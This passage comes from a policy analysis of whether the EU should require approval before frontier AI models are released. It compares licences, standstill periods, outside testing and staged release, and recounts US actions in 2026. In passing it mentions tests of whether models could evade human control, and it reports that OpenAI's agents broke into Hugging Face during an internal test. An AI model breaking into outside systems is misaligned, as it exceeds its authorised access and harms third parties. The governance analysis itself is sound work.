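This claim is the hardest to defend. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of AI), and no agreed evaluation methods even for cyber, chemical and biological abilities. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other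 tools.

An authority with poor tests would sometimes approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. A mistaken approval could be worse than none, because customers would be less careful and the provider could cite the approval in court.

An authority could still be useful without perfect tests. Much of its work would be checking the company's own evidence for missing tests and for alarming results that the company had explained away. Governments also have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that companies lack. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use these in model tests barely exist in the United States. The Commission would face a further difficulty, because member states hold most of the EU's expertise of this kind.

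Some governments already test models before release. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This is good evidence that such testing is feasible, but it doesn't show how many dangers the tests missed.

Inconclusive test results are a bigger practical problem for licensing than wrong ones. Suppose a company cannot prove that its model would never evade human control, and the authority cannot prove that it would. A strict authority would refuse nearly every advanced model, and a lenient one would approve nearly all of them. Until the tests improve, the decision would depend more on how strict the authority is than on the model.

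### What the delay costs

Castro contrasts the months it takes to develop a model with the five to nine years the US Federal Aviation Administration takes to review a new aircraft. Nobody proposes to hold AI models for that long, but the example shows how far an approval process can lag behind the pace of an industry. Even a short delay means that doctors, programmers and security teams have to keep using a weaker model.

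A review is worth its delay if:

p × d × H > C

Here p is the probability that the release would cause a serious irreversible harm without the review, d is the probability that the review prevents that harm, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the delay.

The earlier provider earned an extra €250 million a month from its new model, so a 35-day delay would cost it about €288 million. The table uses that amount as C and shows how likely the harm must be for the review to pay for itself. The other figures are assumptions.

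| Size of the harm | Chance that the review prevents it | Break-even probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 billion | 5% | About 1 release in 17 |
| €100 billion | 30% | About 1 release in 100 |
| €1 trillion | 30% | About 1 release in 1,000 |

Supporters of approval will believe the last row, while opponents will believe the first. Both can agree that better tests matter a great deal, because if detection improves sixfold, the review becomes worthwhile for risks one-sixth as likely.

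Lost revenue is also a rough measure of what society loses. It overstates the loss when customers would have switched from a rival's model, and understates it when the model is worth more to customers than they pay for it.

### Four designs

Approval before release could work differently from the procedure for medicines. The main alternatives differ in who makes the final decision and what happens if the authority misses its deadline.

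| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How long it takes | If the authority is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full licence | The authority | A complete file from the company, plus answers to questions | EU medicines: up to 210 days of assessment, then a formal decision | The product stays off the market |
| Standstill period | The company, unless the authority objects | A notification with supporting documents | EU mergers: 25 working days in the first phase | The company may go ahead |
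| Compulsory outside testing without a veto | The company | Test results from an outside evaluator | Until a fixed deadline | The company may release the model |
| Staged release | The company, or a government that controls each stage | Experience with a small group of users | GPT-5.6: 12 days from preview to government go-ahead | The model stays with the small group |

#### A full licence

For most new kinds of medicine, a company applies to the European Medicines Agency with the results of its laboratory work and clinical trials. The agency's experts have up to 210 days to assess them. The clock stops while the company answers questions, so the process often takes more than a year. The agency then gives an opinion and the Commission decides, normally within 67 days. An accelerated assessment of 150 days is available for medicines of major public health interest.

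OpenAI averages 65 days between major releases, so a 210-day wait would cover more than three of them. A model would be out of date before anyone could buy it, or the company would have to release much less often. The wait is workable for medicines because the molecule does not change during it and a successful drug sells for years.

The agency can also judge a drug by standards that drug companies and regulators have spent decades agreeing on, for how to run a trial and how strong the evidence must be. AI has no equivalent standards, which seems a stronger argument against copying the medicines system than the delay approval would cause.

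#### A standstill period

EU merger control is a closer precedent for approving model releases. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it. The first phase of review lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, which it can extend.

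If the Commission misses the deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. This protects companies from indefinite delay and forces the Commission to concentrate on the deals that worry it. The Commission clears more than 90% of mergers in the first phase. Companies that complete a deal before it is approved risk a fine of up to 10% of their turnover, more than three times the AI Act's maximum.

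Companies usually discuss a merger with the Commission for weeks or months before notifying it, because the official 25-day period begins only once the notification is complete. A standstill for AI models could work the same way, since the AI Office already receives a notification and a safety framework long before most releases.

#### A standstill of 25 working days in practice

Without public holidays, 25 working days are 35 calendar days. The table compares them with the release intervals calculated earlier.

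| Release interval | Days | Standstill as a share of the interval | Reviews per company per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's average | 62 | 56% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI's average | 65 | 54% | 5.6 |
| Google's shortest interval | 93 | 38% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 | 9% | 0.9 |

Even with a share of 54%, OpenAI could keep releasing models every 65 days, because it could train the next one while the last one waited for approval. Each would arrive five weeks later than it otherwise would. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after only 29 days, so its wait would have begun before GPT-5.1's had ended.

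At these rates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would need about 15 reviews a year. If seven more providers released models as often as Google, the total would be about 43, and on average four reviews would be open at once. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so it could assign ten to each review, but that would leave no one for other work.

That load is heavy but conceivable. The second phase would strain the system, because an extra 90 working days would bring the total to 161 calendar days, two and a half times the interval between OpenAI's releases. The Commission would need to reserve this phase for models that looked seriously dangerous, and companies would try hard to avoid it.

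The number of reviews depends on what triggers one. If every release of the kind Anthropic documented at length in spring 2026 needed a review, Anthropic alone would need about 17 a year. If only a new pre-training run triggered a review, OpenAI might need only one, but it could then release a much stronger version from the same run without a check. A better trigger would be a material increase in dangerous abilities, which the Code of Practice already requires companies to test for. Each company would decide whether its model qualified, so the AI Office would have to check some of the models that companies said did not.

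The company in the earlier example, which plans to release its model on day 180, would have to file its complete evidence by day 145. Its outside tests, which need 28 days, would have to begin by day 117 instead of day 152. That would leave 27 days after pre-training, instead of 62, for the training that shapes how the model behaves. If that were too little, the release would move to day 215.

Companies normally keep improving a model until launch. During a standstill they would have to stop, or the AI Office would be reviewing a different version from the one they released. The rules could allow small fixes, including better safeguards, and restart the standstill after any change that made the model more capable.

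#### Compulsory outside testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed this design for the United States on 2 June 2026. According to Khan, its blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each of the most advanced models before release, but would not let it block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

A bad result would still matter because the company would know about it, and releasing the model anyway would look reckless in court if something went wrong. But Khan points out that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity allows, since a company can wait for the deadline to pass if the evaluator is overworked. The blueprint would keep liability for severe harms as a backstop but doesn't specify how that liability should work.

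The Code of Practice has a weaker version of this design, because signatories can avoid outside testing if a model resembles an older one or if they cannot find an evaluator. If the EU removed those exceptions and had the AI Office assign the evaluator, its system would be close to what OpenAI suggested for the US government.

Anthropic published a stricter proposal eight days after OpenAI's. An independent evaluator would assess the company's risk report, and an agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases on any of four grounds. These include the evaluator having too little time or access, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk. To stop companies from choosing the most generous evaluator ("evaluator shopping"), the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. The proposal resembles a licence only when something has gone wrong, because a company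 with a clean evaluation would not have to wait for the agency to agree.

#### Staged release

A company can also give a model to a few trusted users first and widen access as it learns more. This lets the people who defend computer systems use the model before attackers do, which partly addresses OpenAI's complaint that government access processes keep the best tools from defenders. Real users also find problems that testers miss.

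The design is weaker against dangers that a small, well-behaved group will not reveal. For example, twenty banks and software companies will not try to make a pathogen. The design also does not work for models with published weights. Someone also has to choose the first users, and CEPS notes that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be included.

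### What happened in the United States

The United States tried a mixture of these designs in 2026, which is the closest thing to an experiment with government control over releases.

After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House considered requiring companies to prove their models safe before release. Castro reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the government's review of medicines. By May the idea had become a plan for voluntary testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they supported the plan, according to Fortune (2026). The local broadcaster KRDO reported that some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump dropped the planned order on the day he was due to sign it, after a late push against it by David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

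Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the review period had been cut from 90 days to 30, or from 138% to 46% of the average time between OpenAI's releases. The 30 days come before a model goes to other "trusted partners", so the public might wait longer. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

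The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order nonetheless sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a mandatory system would need. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, which was closer to a mandatory system than the order's wording suggested. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the eventual settlement a fragile truce.

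On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic.

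The government went from a limited preview to a go-ahead in 12 days, about a third of the 35-day standstill, but it had already been discussing the model with OpenAI for a month. Outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it tested the model or whether the wait made anyone safer.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the US government had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could face an EU demand for access before release and a US ban on providing it.

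### Favouritism and capture

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to withhold approval, and with it a company's revenue, could demand concessions in return, perhaps for good purposes at first and later to restrict speech. It cites China, where the government can veto AI products and the content they may generate. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, similarly fears that a president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

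The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the American system for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the models, because these centres do not depend on AI companies for money.

Companies can also capture the authority. An agency that needs a company's engineers to explain the company's model may come to see risk as they do. Large firms can also afford the lawyers and testing teams that a licence would require. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance.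 Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they try to join the leading developers.

The charge has some merit, because OpenAI could live on the revenue from its previous model during a standstill, whereas a newcomer with one product would earn nothing. But a company spending tens of millions of euros or more on training can probably survive five weeks without revenue, and a rule that covered only the most capable models would not apply to most start-ups. An open-ended licence would be much harder on newcomers, because investors could not tell when the product would go on sale.

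Amodei asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, a law professor who quotes him, called the export order against Anthropic "standardless". Anthropic suggests in its framework that the agency should act only on listed violations, treat equally capable models alike and, in one version, go to court before imposing anything. The EU would already have some of these protections, since companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. But the Commission also promotes Europe's own AI industry, and an American company waiting for approval while Mistral received it would suspect favoritism. Published criteria and a fixed deadline would make that suspicion easier to test.

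### Models that Europe would not get

A company that dislikes an approval rule can choose not to release its models in the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Google released its Bard chatbot in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions.

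These disputes were mainly about personal data, not the AI Act. They show that companies will withhold a product, but not how often an approval rule would make them do it. A company that stays out of the EU leaves a large market to its competitors. A five-week wait is unlikely to be enough to keep a company out, but a year of questions with no deadline might be.

Approval before release is meant to block models that are too dangerous to sell. It would also delay useful models that are safe enough, which would put European companies at a disadvantage against competitors that got them earlier. A standstill might weaken one reason for companies to keep their models out of the EU. They complain about unpredictability, and an authority that must object within 25 working days or let the release go ahead is more predictable than one that may order a withdrawal at any time. The extra certainty would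 be limited, because the Commission would still need to be able to act on new evidence later.

### Danger before anyone asks for approval

A check at release cannot prevent harm that a model causes before then. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the company would not yet have applied for approval.

A standstill could even increase this risk. The company's most capable model would stay inside the company for five more weeks, where staff might use it to write code or run experiments and thieves might try to copy its weights. If a company could earn more by using a model for its own research than by selling it, it might never apply for approval.

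Medicines regulators address a similar problem by requiring permission for clinical trials, long before a company applies to sell the drug. An equivalent for AI would require a check before a company uses a new model widely inside its own business. The timing would be hard to set, because staff begin trying out early versions during training. A workable point might be when the company lets the model act on company systems without a person approving each step.

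A lighter option is to require risk reports. Anthropic proposes that companies publish one at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than those they offer to customers. At the present pace, six months is nearly three release intervals, so a company could introduce and replace a dangerous internal model between two reports.

### Whether the existing powers are enough

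CEPS argues that Europe does not need a new law, because the Act already covers most of what is needed. It says Europe lacks an AI Office that can test dangerous cyber abilities itself without relying on what developers report. CEPS also wants duties for platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, through which open models reach European users. A licence would not stop those downloads. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

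In July 2026, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that, according to The Next Web, urged the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. If the Office demanded documents early and companies came to expect a test of every important model, the EU might get much of the benefit of pre-release approval without a formal rule.

The argument is strongest on staff and skills. An authority without enough good testers would run a bad licensing system, either delaying every release or approving every application. Under any of the four designs, the authority would have to hire and train testers first, which would improve supervision after release in the meantime.

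Better use of existing powers would not solve the timing problem, however. The AI Office may not have received the full Model Report by release day, in which case even an excellent team could not assess its evidence before the model is released.

Part of the remedy would be fairly easy. The Code could require the full Model Report 25 working days before the release of any model with materially greater dangerous abilities. The company would already have done most of the work, and the AI Office would have time to read the report, repeat a few tests and raise objections. Signatories could accept this without new legislation. Forbidding release during those 25 days, for signatories and non-signatories alike, would require an amendment to the Act.
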